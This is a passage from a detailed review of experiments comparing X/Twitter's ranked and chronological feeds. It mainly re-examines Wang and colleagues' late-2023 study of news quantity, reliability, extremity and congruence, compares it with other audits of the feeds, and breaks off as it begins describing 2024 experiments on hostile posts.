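Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed Trump a year after the experiment, which raises the question of whether the feed was designed to favour conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. They also point out that Twitter's algorithm already favoured the right under earlier management, as Huszár and colleagues found.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the pursuit of engagement explained the shift better than any political aim in the algorithm. On this view, conservative posts did well in 2023 because they drew more reactions, and the same system might push opinions in another direction in a different country. He considered the results compatible with the null findings from Meta's platforms.

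Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the experiment could not distinguish deliberate favouritism from the promotion of whatever holds people's attention, though she saw some indirect evidence for the second explanation. The ranked feed also promoted left-wing activists, whose share of posts rose by about as much as that of conservative activists, but users did not start following more left-wing activists. That suggests conservative activists appealed more to the people who saw them, at least among those who had switched from the chronological feed. She said researchers would need records such as internal logs of changes to the algorithm to learn whether anyone at X had also favoured conservative activists on purpose.

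## Late 2023: three weeks of news exposure on X

Gauthier and colleagues found that news outlets supplied a smaller share of posts in X's ranked feed, but they did not rate the outlets' reliability. Wang and colleagues did rate reliability, in a study that began in November 2023. They recorded what 243 US users of X saw in their desktop browsers over three weeks and looked up the source of each news link. Each person could see only the ranked feed on X's home page for one of those weeks and only the chronological feed for another.

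People saw much less news in the week with the ranked feed than with the chronological feed. The news they saw in the ranked feed came from outlets that were slightly less extreme and slightly less aligned with their own politics. The reliability of the news did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

### An extension that hides one feed

The team's browser extension logged the posts and links people saw anywhere on X, and whether they liked, replied to or reposted each post. It could also alter X's home page so that only one of the two feeds was available. People could then see the other feed on the home page only by using a different browser or a phone. Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, had to ask people to stay on one feed and rely on most of them doing so.

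In the first week, which the team calls the observation phase, the extension only recorded data. At the start of the second week, it randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and in the third week it switched everyone to the other. The last two weeks therefore form a crossover experiment. The observation week always came first, so differences between it and the later weeks could also reflect the passage of time.

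The team registered six hypotheses beforehand. It expected the ranked feed to show people fewer news posts, both in number and as a share of all posts. Partly because of the earlier audits with automated accounts, it also expected the news on the ranked feed to fit users' politics more closely, come from more extreme outlets and be less reliable. It expected people to react to news more often on the ranked feed, too. Only the two predictions about the amount of news proved correct.

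### From 822 recruits to 243 users

Wang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They accepted adults in the United States who used Chrome as their main browser and opened X in it at least a few times a week. Participants earned $5 for each of four surveys, one at the start and one after each of the three weeks.

Of the 822 people who joined and answered the first survey, 243 completed the first week with an assigned feed. The analysis covers only these 243, of whom 218 finished the study.

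Many of the other 579 were probably never assigned a feed, because the team dropped anyone whose browser recorded no posts in the observation week. Losing people before random assignment cannot bias the comparison between feeds, but it means the results describe people who regularly read X on a computer. Losses after assignment are more worrying, since some people may leave because they dislike their feed. The published figures do not show how many of the 579 left after assignment.

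The sample leaned left, although the team had used a screening survey to seek political balance. It contained 153 Democrats (including people who leaned Democratic), 38 independents and 52 Republicans. On the ideological scale, 55 people called themselves extremely liberal and 13 extremely conservative. About two thirds were men, and only two people were 65 or older.

These 243 people saw 846,494 posts over the three weeks, and 14,817 of those posts (1.75%) linked to an outlet that Ad Fontes Media had rated. The paper gives this share as 1.89%, apparently by mistake, since 1.89% is the share of posts that people reacted to. Each person saw an average of about 61 of these news links, so the average outlet rating for any one person is often based on just a few links.

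### Most posts came from outside both feeds

The average participant saw 1,306 posts in the observation week, and two thirds of them appeared in neither home feed. People saw these posts on other users' profiles, in X's Explore section, in its communities and elsewhere on the site.

| Where people saw posts in the observation week | Share of all posts | News density |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 24.0% | 1.6% |
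| Chronological feed | 9.4% | 7.5% |
| Elsewhere on X | 66.6% | 1.0% |

News density was nearly five times as high in the chronological feed as in the ranked one. This comparison isn't randomized, because people chose which feed to open. Only 43% saw posts from both feeds, so the two figures come from partly different groups of people. If keen news readers prefer the chronological feed and follow more newspapers, for example, the gap would exaggerate the effect of ranking.

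In the two assigned weeks, which came in random order, density was 3.26% with the chronological feed and 0.94% with the ranked one. The gap is still large, but these figures include posts from everywhere on X, not only from the assigned feed. Wang and colleagues counted them all because a feed can affect what people do on the rest of the site. For example, someone who sees a stranger's post in the ranked feed may open that person's profile and read twenty more.

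A rough calculation suggests that the other posts explain much of the difference between the two sets of figures. Suppose a third of posts in each assigned week came from the home feed and two thirds from elsewhere, as in the observation week, and each place kept the density shown in the table. Density would then be about 3.2% in the chronological week (⅓ × 7.5 + ⅔ × 1.0) and 1.2% in the ranked week (⅓ × 1.6 + ⅔ × 1.0), close to the measured 3.26% and 0.94%. Which figures to use therefore depends on the question. The 7.5% and 1.6% figures describe the feeds themselves, as used by people who chose them, while the measured figures for the assigned weeks describe everything people saw on X in a browser when software chose the feed for them.

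### Fewer news posts, but more posts overall

The team also compared each person's weeks with one another, using a statistical model that accounts for that person's usual level. The table gives the differences between the assigned weeks, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome, per person per week | Higher with | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
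|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a news link | Chronological feed | 30.3 | 8.72 | 13 to 47 |
| Posts of any kind | Ranked feed | 709 | 157 | 401 to 1,017 |
| Posts liked, replied to or reposted | Ranked feed | 19.75 | 5.32 | 9 to 30 |
| Average extremity of news sources | Chronological feed | 1.219 | 0.364 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Average congruence of news sources | Chronological feed | 2.82 | 1.11 | 0.6 to 5.0 |

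The published P values, such as 0.031 for congruence, are higher than these estimates and standard errors would give, probably because the team corrected for comparing three weeks with one another. That correction would make the intervals about a fifth wider, but all of them would still exclude zero.

People scrolled further in the ranked week, seeing 709 more posts, but they still saw about 30 fewer with news links.

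But the figure of 30 is hard to reconcile with the densities. Participants saw 532,977 posts in the two assigned weeks, or about 1,150 per person per week. If people saw 709 more posts in the ranked week, they saw about 1,500 that week and 800 in the chronological week. At densities of 0.94% and 3.26%, that would be about 14 news posts in the ranked week and 26 in the chronological week, a difference of 12.

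The model may have left out some people who saw no news, or the two calculations may have weighted heavy users differently. Outsiders cannot check, because the team decided not to release the records, which contain participants' whole timelines. Both calculations show that people saw far fewer news posts on the ranked feed, so the direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain than the published interval suggests.

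### Outlets nearer the political centre

News sources were 1.219 points more extreme in the chronological week than in the ranked week, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Extremity can run from 0 to 42, and the averages for the three weeks were all between roughly 5.5 and 7, closer to the centre than the *New York Times* at 8.13. Average extremity was therefore moderate even in the chronological week. That average could still include a few very partisan links among many neutral ones, and the difference between the weeks could come from a small number of users who follow partisan outlets.

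Posts from outside the home feeds also complicate this result. Under the same assumptions, they would supply about 55% of the news links in the ranked week but only 21% in the chronological week, because the chronological feed contains much more news. If news elsewhere on X is less extreme than news in the home feeds, the ranked week will look less extreme even when the two feeds are equally extreme.

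Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average extremity is 7 in both feeds and 5 on the rest of the site. The ranked week would then average 5.9 (0.45 × 7 + 0.55 × 5) and the chronological week 6.6 (0.79 × 7 + 0.21 × 5). That difference of about 0.7 is more than half the gap the team measured. News elsewhere on X could just as well be more extreme than news in the feeds, and the experiment would then understate the difference between the feeds. A separate analysis of links in the home feeds alone would show how much the feeds themselves differ.

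People who saw no news links in a week have no average for that week, unless the team counted it as zero. Such weeks were presumably more common with the ranked feed, so the comparison may rely more on people who see plenty of news on either feed.

### How the congruence score works in practice

The congruence score is an outlet's slant multiplied by the user's ideology (from −3 to +3), so a *Times* link scores 24.39 for an extremely liberal user and −8.13 for a slightly conservative one.

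Suppose each of these users sees two *Times* links and one link to a perfectly neutral outlet in the chronological week, then one of each in the ranked week. A neutral link scores zero.

| User | Chronological week | Ranked week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely liberal (−3) | (24.39 + 24.39 + 0) / 3 = 16.26 | (24.39 + 0) / 2 = 12.20 | −4.07 |
| Slightly conservative (+1) | (−8.13 − 8.13 + 0) / 3 = −5.42 | (−8.13 + 0) / 2 = −4.07 | +1.36 |
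| Average of the two | 5.42 | 4.07 | −1.36 |

Both users see the same links, and the news becomes more moderate for both. It becomes less congruent for the liberal and more congruent for the conservative, but average congruence falls because the liberal's score has three times the weight.

Something similar could have happened in the experiment. Left-leaning participants outnumbered right-leaning ones by 158 to 50, and more of them were at the extreme end of the scale. If each person counts in proportion to their distance from zero, left-leaning users have about 78% of the total weight. The 35 people in the middle score zero whatever they see. The drop of 2.82 points therefore mostly describes liberals, and it could have come from their news moving towards the centre, without any increase in news from the other side.

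Average congruence was between about 7 and 11 in all three weeks, so people mainly saw outlets on their own side whichever feed they had. The results from the observation week also suggest this.

| Group and type of link | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users: news links from right-leaning outlets | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Right-leaning users: news links from left-leaning outlets | 13.5% | 11.8% |

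Links from the other side were slightly more common in the ranked feed for left-leaning users, but almost all the news they saw there still came from outlets on the left or in the middle. Milli and colleagues had found a much larger increase for left-leaning users, but they counted political posts of all kinds. For right-leaning users, links from the other side were slightly less common in the ranked feed, though the ranked feeds contained so few news links that a few dozen posts could change these figures. Neither difference comes from random assignment.

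### No clear difference in reliability

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in news reliability between the assigned weeks, although they had expected the ranked feed to show less reliable news. Average reliability was roughly 39 to 41 on Ad Fontes' scale from 0 to 64 in all three weeks, so any difference was probably small.

In the abstract, however, the team describes news in the ranked feed as "slightly more reliable", and in the conclusion it says quality was higher. The estimate evidently favoured the ranked feed, but the data are also compatible with no difference, and perhaps with slightly less reliable news there. The claim of "higher quality" in the paper's title therefore depends on the results for extremity and congruence.

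The reliability of the news people saw varied more clearly with their politics than with their feed. Conservatives saw less reliable news on either feed (coefficient −1.02, standard error 0.15). The coefficient is probably the change for each step on the seven-point ideological scale, in which case extremely conservative users saw outlets that scored about six points lower than those extremely liberal users saw. Feed assignment cannot explain this difference, which is between people who follow different accounts.

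### More reactions, but not to news

People reacted to about 20 more posts a week on the ranked feed. Most of the increase could come from seeing more posts. Participants reacted to 1.89% of posts overall, and at that rate 709 extra posts would bring about 13 extra reactions. The ranked feed may have produced the other seven or so by showing posts people were more inclined to react to, as Twitter designed it to do, but both estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

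Users may also run out of new posts on a chronological feed. Someone who follows 50 quiet accounts can catch up in a few minutes, while the ranked feed can keep adding posts from strangers. The team reported how many posts people saw, not how long they spent, so the extra 709 could include many that people barely glanced at.

For news alone, likes, replies and reposts did not differ significantly between the weeks. The team had predicted more of them on the ranked feed, as the experiment on Facebook and Instagram had found. The paper describes its sixth hypothesis as confirmed because reactions overall increased, but the registered hypothesis was about news.

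The study leaves open whether people reacted to news more often on one feed than on the other. They reacted to less than one news post a week on average, and the estimated difference between the feeds was 0.31 posts, with a standard error of 0.16. The confidence interval runs from almost no difference to about 0.6 posts, which would be large relative to that average. The study also can't show whether people were more likely to react to a given news post on the ranked feed, because there were so few reactions that a few users who react often could determine the result.

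### Satisfaction and trust after each week

The order of the feeds was random, so comparing the surveys after the two assigned weeks can show whether the feed affected how people felt about X. Satisfaction with the site was almost the same after the chronological week (3.23 out of 5) and the ranked week (3.21). The feeds also did not measurably change how credible people found the news they saw on X or how much they trusted it.

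People had been more satisfied after the observation week (3.38). Wang and colleagues think participants disliked losing the choice between feeds, since many had been switching back and forth. That is plausible, but everyone had the observation week first, so satisfaction may also have fallen because people lost interest in a paid study or grew irritated with the extension or the repeated surveys.

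The drop also differed by party. Democrats' average satisfaction fell from 3.13 after the observation week to 2.91 and 2.93 after the next two weeks. Republicans' fell from 4.04 to 3.93, then rose to 4.13. If losing the choice of feed caused the drop, it either bothered Democrats more or no longer bothered Republicans by the end.

The team concluded that people's perceptions are harder to change than their behaviour, but acknowledged that a week on each feed may have been too short. The survey covered X and its news but not political opinions or affective polarization, so the results neither support nor contradict the shift in opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks. Stephanie Wang described the ranked feed as "milder and overall less polarizing" in the Annenberg School for Communication's account of the research. The evidence supports "milder" as a description of the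 outlets that news links led to, but the team did not test whether the feed made people less polarized.

### Correlations between news and perceptions

The team also related the news each person saw across all three weeks to that person's survey answers. These results are correlational because the team randomized which feed people had in each week, but not how partisan or reliable their news was, which depends heavily on whom they follow.

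People whose news came from more conservative outlets rated the news on their timeline as more conservative. A 10-point difference in average slant was associated with an 8.5-point difference in ratings on a 100-point survey scale. Wang and colleagues infer that people noticed changes in their feeds. Much of the relationship could instead come from differences between people. For example, a liberal who follows liberal newspapers can correctly call her timeline liberal without noticing any change from week to week. The model includes a separate baseline for each person, but its estimate still depends partly on comparisons between people.

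People who saw more conservative news rated a typical Republican's timeline as less conservative and a typical Democrat's as less liberal, even after the team controlled for participants' own party. They therefore imagined a smaller gap between the two sides than people who saw more liberal news did. The slant of people's own news was not related to how biased they thought news on X was in general, or to which side they thought the algorithm favoured. The team said that these patterns cannot establish cause and effect.

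Oddly, people who saw more reliable news trusted it slightly less. Each additional point of reliability was associated with 0.03 points less trust and 0.02 points less perceived credibility, both on five-point scales. Political differences could explain this. Conservatives saw less reliable outlets, and Republicans trusted news on X more than Democrats did (3.53 compared with 2.85 after the observation week). That would produce a negative correlation even if an outlet's reliability had no effect on trust.

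Alvin Zhou, another of the researchers, told the Annenberg School for Communication that participants found news less credible just because they had read it on social media, and less reliable still if it expressed opposing views. In the survey printed with the paper, participants rated the news they saw on X as a whole. They did not rate particular articles or the same news elsewhere, so the survey does not test either claim.

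### Phones, carryover and missing headlines

The extension worked only in a desktop browser. It neither recorded nor changed what people saw on their phones, so participants could still use the ranked feed there during their chronological week. This probably matters most for the surveys, whose questions covered X in general. If someone does 80% of their scrolling on a phone, changing the feed on their laptop affects only a fifth of what they see, so an unchanged survey answer is weak evidence about the feed's effect.

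Phone use could also affect the count of posts. A participant who disliked the chronological feed may have switched for the week to the phone app, where the ranked feed was still available. The desktop browser would then have logged fewer posts even if the participant used X just as much. The 709 extra posts in the ranked week are therefore a difference in desktop use, and some of that difference may come from participants switching devices.

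There was no break between the two assigned weeks, so the first could influence the second. If people who had the ranked feed first followed new accounts they found there, as Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest, their two feeds would become more alike, so the true differences could be slightly larger than the measured ones. Randomizing the order keeps the carryover from all falling on one feed but does not remove it. Using only the first assigned week would avoid the problem, but it would mean comparing two different groups of about 120 people instead of comparing each person with themselves.

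Some answers drifted over the study. On a scale where 0 is extremely liberal and 100 extremely conservative, Democrats placed the news on their own timeline at 37 after the observation week, 40 after the next week and 43 after the last. Since roughly half the participants had each feed in each assigned week, a simple difference between the feeds would not cause a steady rise. The rise could reflect carryover, changes in the news or practice with the question. Some Democrats had also left the study by the last survey.

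Participants didn't know the study's exact purpose, but they could see that a tab was missing and knew that someone was recording their browsing. Either could have changed their behavior. The news measures also leave out outlets that Ad Fontes had not rated, and the team suggested repeating the analysis with another company's ratings.

During much of the fieldwork, X was hiding the headlines on links. Some of the gap in news density, and perhaps some of the scarcity of reactions to news, may therefore be specific to those few months. Danaë Metaxa, who worked on the study, told the Annenberg School for Communication that the ranked feed might not stay mild, since users have very little control over the algorithm.

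## Fewer news links: are they also more reliable and less extreme?

In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang and colleagues warned that mistrustful users who choose the chronological feed may get lower-quality content without realising it. "Quality" here is an average over the news links a person sees, which doesn't show how many good and bad links a feed contains. When one feed has more than three times as many links as the other, the feed with the higher average can still have fewer good links or more bad ones.

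### Shares and counts

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, feeds contained 32.6 news links per 1,000 posts in the chronological week and 9.4 in the ranked week. The team did not publish the share of links that led to unreliable outlets, so the shares used here, 10% in the chronological week and 8% in the ranked week, are hypothetical.

| Per 1,000 posts | Chronological | Ranked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
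| News links | 32.6 | 9.4 | −23.2 |
| Links to unreliable outlets | 3.3 | 0.8 | −2.5 |
| Links to reliable outlets | 29.3 | 8.6 | −20.7 |

A low count of unreliable links is weak evidence that a feed's news is good, because the count also falls when a feed shows less news. The ranked feed shows about 2.5 fewer unreliable links than the chronological feed and about 20.7 fewer reliable ones, or roughly eight fewer reliable links for each unreliable link avoided. Nearly all of the drop in unreliable links comes from the drop in quantity. If 10% of links were unreliable in both feeds, the ranked feed would still have 2.3 fewer unreliable links. The unreliable share in the ranked feed could rise to about 35% before it contained as many unreliable links as the chronological feed.

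People also scroll further on the ranked feed. If they see about 1,500 posts a week there and 800 on the chronological feed, as the experiment's totals suggest, they would see about 1.5 fewer unreliable links a week and 10.5 fewer reliable ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm an unreliable story does compared with the good a reliable one does, and on what fills the other 23 places in every 1,000 posts. These may be jokes, sports clips or activists' claims, which outlet ratings don't cover.

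Duskin and colleagues ran automated accounts in November 2022 and reported actual link counts, though these cover all links, not only links to news. The table converts their totals to rates per 1,000 posts.

| Politics of the accounts followed | Low-quality links (chronological → ranked) | All other links (chronological → ranked) | Other links lost for each low-quality link avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
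| Left-leaning | 7.1 → 1.1 | 186 → 11 | 29 |
| Neutral | 25.0 → 12.3 | 213 → 49 | 13 |
| Right-leaning | 57.6 → 6.7 | 137 → 15 | 2.4 |

Seeing fewer news links benefited the right-leaning accounts much more, because nearly a third of their links were low-quality on either feed. The share of their sessions with at least one low-quality link fell from 92.5% on the chronological feed to 27% on the ranked one. For left-leaning accounts, that share fell from 29% to 6%, even though the links on their ranked feed were more than twice as likely to be low-quality as those on their chronological feed.

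Ranking can in principle raise the average quality of what users see. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) simulated a Twitter-like network that showed users messages either newest first or by popularity. Popularity ranking concentrated attention on fewer messages and raised average quality from 0.423 to 0.482. This result depends on how the simulated users behave, and real users may make different kinds of messages popular.

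In the observational study *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, Corsi (2023) analysed about 2.7 million posts on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. Posts linking to low-credibility sites got more views than other posts with similar engagement from accounts with similar numbers of followers. Corsi takes this as a sign that the algorithm may have helped false content spread. But the view counts combine the ranked and chronological feeds, and a post with more views for the same engagement may have appealed less to the people who saw it.

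### What "no significant difference" allows

Wang and colleagues predicted that news in the ranked feed would be less reliable, but their null result supported neither that prediction nor the opposite claim.

Suppose the average outlet in the ranked week scored 0.5 points higher on Ad Fontes Media's 64-point reliability scale, with a standard error of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.7 to 1.7. The ranked feed's news could then be anywhere from slightly less reliable to somewhat more reliable, but a gap of three points either way would be unlikely. If researchers had decided beforehand that differences under two points were too small to matter, they could conclude that the feeds were about equally reliable. Wang and colleagues did not set such a threshold.

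Other researchers have nevertheless repeated the claim in the abstract that the ranked feed's news was "slightly more reliable". Duskin and colleagues, for example, describe the ranked feed's sources in that experiment as "marginally more trustworthy".

Two feeds could have the same average reliability score even if one contained more links to very unreliable outlets. Ten links to outlets that score 40 average 40. Eight links to outlets that score 46 and two to outlets that score 16 also average 40, but only this second set includes very unreliable sources.

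### People who see no news

People who see no news links in a week have no average reliability score for that week, which probably happens more often on the ranked feed. If links appear at random, someone who averages four news links a week on the chronological feed and two on the ranked feed has about a 2% chance of seeing none in a chronological week and a 14% chance in a ranked week.

Losing these people can change the average even if nobody's news changes. Consider three invented users.

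| User | Chronological week | Ranked week |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 links, average reliability 45 | 6 links, average reliability 45 |
| Ben | 5 links, average reliability 40 | 1 link, reliability 40 |
| Carl | 1 link, reliability 20 | No links |
| Average of the users' scores | 35 | 42.5 |

The average rises by 7.5 points only because Carl drops out. Pooling all the links gives a much smaller rise, from 43.1 to 44.3, because Ana's links dominate both weeks. Comparing each person with themselves across the two weeks shows no change for Ana or Ben, and this comparison can't be made for Carl.

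Wang and colleagues' model adjusts for each person's usual level, which should remove most of this distortion. The team does not explain in the paper how it handled weeks without news. Entering them as zero would have made the ranked week look both less extreme and less reliable just because it had less news, since zero means perfectly centrist on the extremity scale and completely unreliable on the reliability scale.

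### How well the ratings agree

These comparisons also depend on the outlet ratings. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, including those from Ad Fontes Media, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Raters therefore mostly agree on which outlets are better, which gives some confidence in comparisons of two feeds' average reliability.

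The raters agree less on where "unreliable" begins. Lin and colleagues converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers use a cut-off of 0.60, following NewsGuard's guidance. Of the outlets Ad Fontes had rated, 29% fell below it, compared with 80% of those that a group of professional fact-checkers had rated. Much of this gap arises because the lists covered different outlets. The fact-checkers had rated only 60 sites, and two thirds of these were hyperpartisan or published fake news.

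But raters also disagree about the same outlet. Fox News scored 0.61 with Ad Fontes, 0.57 with NewsGuard and 0.48 with the fact-checkers, so only Ad Fontes puts it above the cut-off. If 3 of the 32.6 chronological links in the earlier example led to Fox News, switching from a rater that puts it above the cut-off to one that puts it below would raise the unreliable share from 10% to 19% without any change in the feed. Counts of unreliable links are therefore more sensitive to the choice of rater than average scores are.

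Another problem with lists of bad sites is that any site missing from the list is treated as acceptable. Duskin and colleagues used the Iffy Index, which lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check considers low in credibility. In Lin and colleagues' data, whatdoesitmean.com scored 0 with the fact-checkers and 0.11 with Media Bias/Fact Check, yet it was not on the Iffy Index.

All these ratings describe outlets rather than articles. According to Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, Ad Fontes scores an outlet from a sample of its content. Lin and colleagues note that low-rated sites often republish stories from better sources, such as the Associated Press, and that accurate newspapers sometimes publish slanted articles.

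Such errors matter because a ranked feed selects posts that people are likely to react to, and these may not be typical of an outlet's articles. Suppose a newspaper posts 70 stories a day, most of them about council budgets, weather and court cases. Someone who scrolls through a full day of the chronological feed sees them all, while the ranked feed might show only the three angriest opinion columns. Every link to the newspaper gets the same score, so the outlet's rating would not reflect the change. The error could also go the other way if readers reacted most to the paper's careful investigations.

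### The dispute over outlets and articles

The result of one Facebook study depended on whether outlets or articles were rated. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) used data on 208 million users to examine political news on Facebook during the 2020 US election. They measured ideological segregation, which is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same sources and 1 if they see entirely different ones. They compared the people who could have seen a link, because a friend, page or group had shared it, with the people whose feeds showed it.

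When the team grouped links by website, segregation was higher after ranking than before, so they concluded that the algorithm increased it. In a critical letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Solomon Messing, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, pointed out that segregation was about the same before and after ranking when the team analysed each web page separately.

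Messing's longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), suggests how this could happen. Sites such as YouTube and Reddit host material from both sides, so they look politically mixed even if each video or discussion has a one-sided audience. If the algorithm ranks links to these sites low, the remaining links will look more segregated.

Suppose liberals could see ten articles from a liberal newspaper and ten liberal YouTube videos, and conservatives could see ten articles from a conservative newspaper and ten conservative YouTube videos. The two groups have no pages in common, so segregation by page is 1. Segregation by website is only 0.5, because all the videos count as coming from the same site. If ranking removes the videos, segregation by website rises to 1, even though the groups shared no pages to begin with.

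González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same issue that the overall average hid opposite effects. Ranking greatly reduced segregation in links shared in Facebook groups but increased it in links shared by friends and pages, and among people with a strong interest in politics. Ranking also pushed audiences further from the political centre, particularly on the right, whether measured by website or by page. Messing had described some of the increases as traces, but González-Bailón and Lazer called them substantively and statistically significant.

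Messing is right that the page-level data show no overall increase in segregation, and the reply provides no evidence of one. The reply is also right that an average near zero does not mean the algorithm has no effect. The study cannot show how a ranked feed differs from a chronological one, because it compared what people could have seen with what they did see and did not assign anyone a different feed.

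Messing cited the supplement to Guess and colleagues' experiment, in which Facebook's ranked feed showed users less political content from like-minded sources and less political news from partisan sources than the chronological feed did. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the experiment covered only about 23,000 users and that, across all content, ranking increased posts from like-minded sources more than it reduced posts from the other side.

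That last point mixes up two results, since Guess and colleagues found that ranking slightly increased the other side's share too. It also concerns every kind of post, including family photos, whereas Messing was writing about politics. If Messing is right, Facebook and X may be more alike than Wang and colleagues thought when they wrote that Facebook's algorithm had not moderated people's news. But Facebook's ranked feed also contained less political content overall, so people could have seen a smaller amount of partisan news even if the remaining news was no milder.

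Analysing individual articles doesn't remove every problem, because a story's audience is not the same as its slant. Munger's *Unbundling and Abundance* describes research by Green and colleagues on the *Wall Street Journal*, which researchers usually classify as centrist or centre-right. Judged by who shared them, few of its stories were centrist; some circulated only on the right and others only on the left. Those stories weren't necessarily slanted, since Republicans, for example, may eagerly share a neutral report about a Democratic senator's indictment because the facts suit them.

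### Milder links among more partisan posts

Milli and colleagues found more partisan posts in Twitter's ranked feed, while Wang and colleagues found that its news links came from less extreme outlets. Both findings can be right because news links are a small part of the political content in a feed. In the week Wang and colleagues observed, 1.6% of posts in the ranked feed had a news link. Gauthier and colleagues classed about half of the ranked feed as political. If both figures applied to the same feed, 1,000 posts would include 16 with news links and about 500 political posts.

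Suppose 100 posts in a chronological feed include eight links to centrist outlets, four links to partisan outlets and ten activist posts without links. In the ranked feed, 100 posts include three centrist links, one partisan link and 20 activist posts. The partisan share of news links falls from a third to a quarter, but partisan posts, including the activist ones, rise from 14 to 21.

Gauthier and colleagues found a shift from news outlets to activists and entertainment accounts. Milli and colleagues' counts for individual accounts show a similar change. Across all sessions, posts from Fox News fell from 266 in the chronological feeds to 68 in the ranked ones, and those from the *Washington Post* fell from 250 to 62. Posts from Ron Filipkowski, a prominent critic of Donald Trump, rose from 66 to 210, and those from the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec rose from 123 to 171. Readers placed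 12% of political posts in the chronological feed at the far left or far right, compared with 18% in the ranked feed.

A measure based on links excludes what activists write in posts without links. It can also misclassify posts that have them. If an activist shares a *New York Times* crime report with a furious comment about Democrats, the link still counts as mildly liberal. The approach also limits which platforms researchers can compare. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* used links to rated outlets to define quality, so each of the seven platforms it covers had to let users post outside links.

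Even for news alone, other studies of Twitter and X do not clearly confirm that ranking favours moderate sources. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, liberal and conservative outlets together supplied 44% of news outlets' posts in each feed. However, these categories were too broad to show a change from strongly to mildly partisan outlets.

Duskin and colleagues measured the slant of linked sites from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). For accounts with neutral networks, the average was −0.4 in the chronological feed and 2.2 in the ranked one. For accounts with right-leaning networks, it was 4.6 in the chronological feed and 5.5 in the ranked one. The team considered these shifts too small to be meaningful. For accounts that mostly see right-leaning sites, the change suggests slightly more extreme sources in the ranked feed, although average slant does not measure extremity.

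### The studies side by side

The table gives the direction of each result in the ranked feed, compared with the chronological feed.

| Study and fieldwork | What the researchers counted | Amount of news | Reliability | Extremity | Exposure to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues, Twitter, 2020 | People reached by links to news articles | Wider reach | No measure | Partisan outlets gained somewhat more reach, depending on the ratings | No measure |
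| Bandy and Diakopoulos, Twitter, 2020 | Posts shown to automated accounts | Fewer links | Junk sites and major brands both had a larger share of exposure | No clear change in linked sites | Fewer posts from accounts popular on both sides |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | All content, by source | Less political content | Less content from untrustworthy sources | Less political news from partisan sources | Slightly larger share, as for the user's own side |
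| Duskin and colleagues, Twitter, 2022 | Posts shown to automated accounts | Fewer links | Fewer low-quality links, but a larger share of links for left-leaning and neutral accounts | Linked sites slightly further right for neutral and right-leaning accounts | Authors slightly further right for all groups |
| Milli and colleagues, Twitter, February 2023 | Top ten posts, rated by users | Fewer links | No measure | More partisan posts | More for left-leaning users, no change for right-leaning ones |
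| Gauthier and colleagues, X, summer 2023 | Posts, by type of account and slant | Fewer posts from news outlets | No measure | Same partisan share among news posts, more activist posts | More for Democrats |
| Wang and colleagues, X, late 2023 | Links to rated news outlets | Fewer news links | No significant difference | Less extreme outlets | News matched users' politics less closely |

The studies agree most clearly on the amount of news. Every study of Twitter or X that counted links or news outlets' posts found fewer in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This held for automated accounts and real users, before and after Elon Musk bought the company. Huszár and colleagues' results differ only because they measured reach.

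The studies show no such agreement on reliability. Guess and colleagues measured content from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged, on a platform that demoted those sources. Duskin and colleagues counted links to blacklisted sites, and Wang and colleagues averaged outlets' scores. The three results are compatible, but together they are not evidence that ranking makes news more reliable.

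In each study of real users on X, left-leaning people also saw more from the other side in the ranked feed. Right-leaning users, whom Gauthier and colleagues grouped with independents, did not see the same increase. A general shift to the right would produce this pattern, because it would show liberals more posts from their opponents and conservatives more from their allies. Duskin and colleagues found a small rightward shift for all their groups, of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1.

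Posts from accounts that users don't follow may explain some of the increase. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found that, among accounts users already followed, ranking strongly favoured those from the user's own community. A ranked feed could therefore show a liberal user more posts from the liberals she follows and fewer from the conservatives she follows, but still raise her overall exposure to conservatives by adding posts from accounts she doesn't follow.

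## 2024–2026: experiments that change one part of the feed

Switching someone from a chronological feed to a ranked one changes the order, sources, topics and number of posts at once. If their opinions then shift, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, any of these changes could be the cause.

A null result is just as hard to interpret, because the effects of two changes can cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed in 2020, for example, was more civil than the ranked feed but also more political. If the greater civility made people like their opponents more and the additional political content made them like their opponents less, affective polarization could stay the same.

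In 2024 and 2025, researchers ran experiments that left people on their usual ranked feed and changed one kind of content in it, or changed only which news outlets people followed.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested how hostile partisan posts affected 1,256 US users of X in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. Participants had to be Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their ranked feed had to be about politics or social issues.

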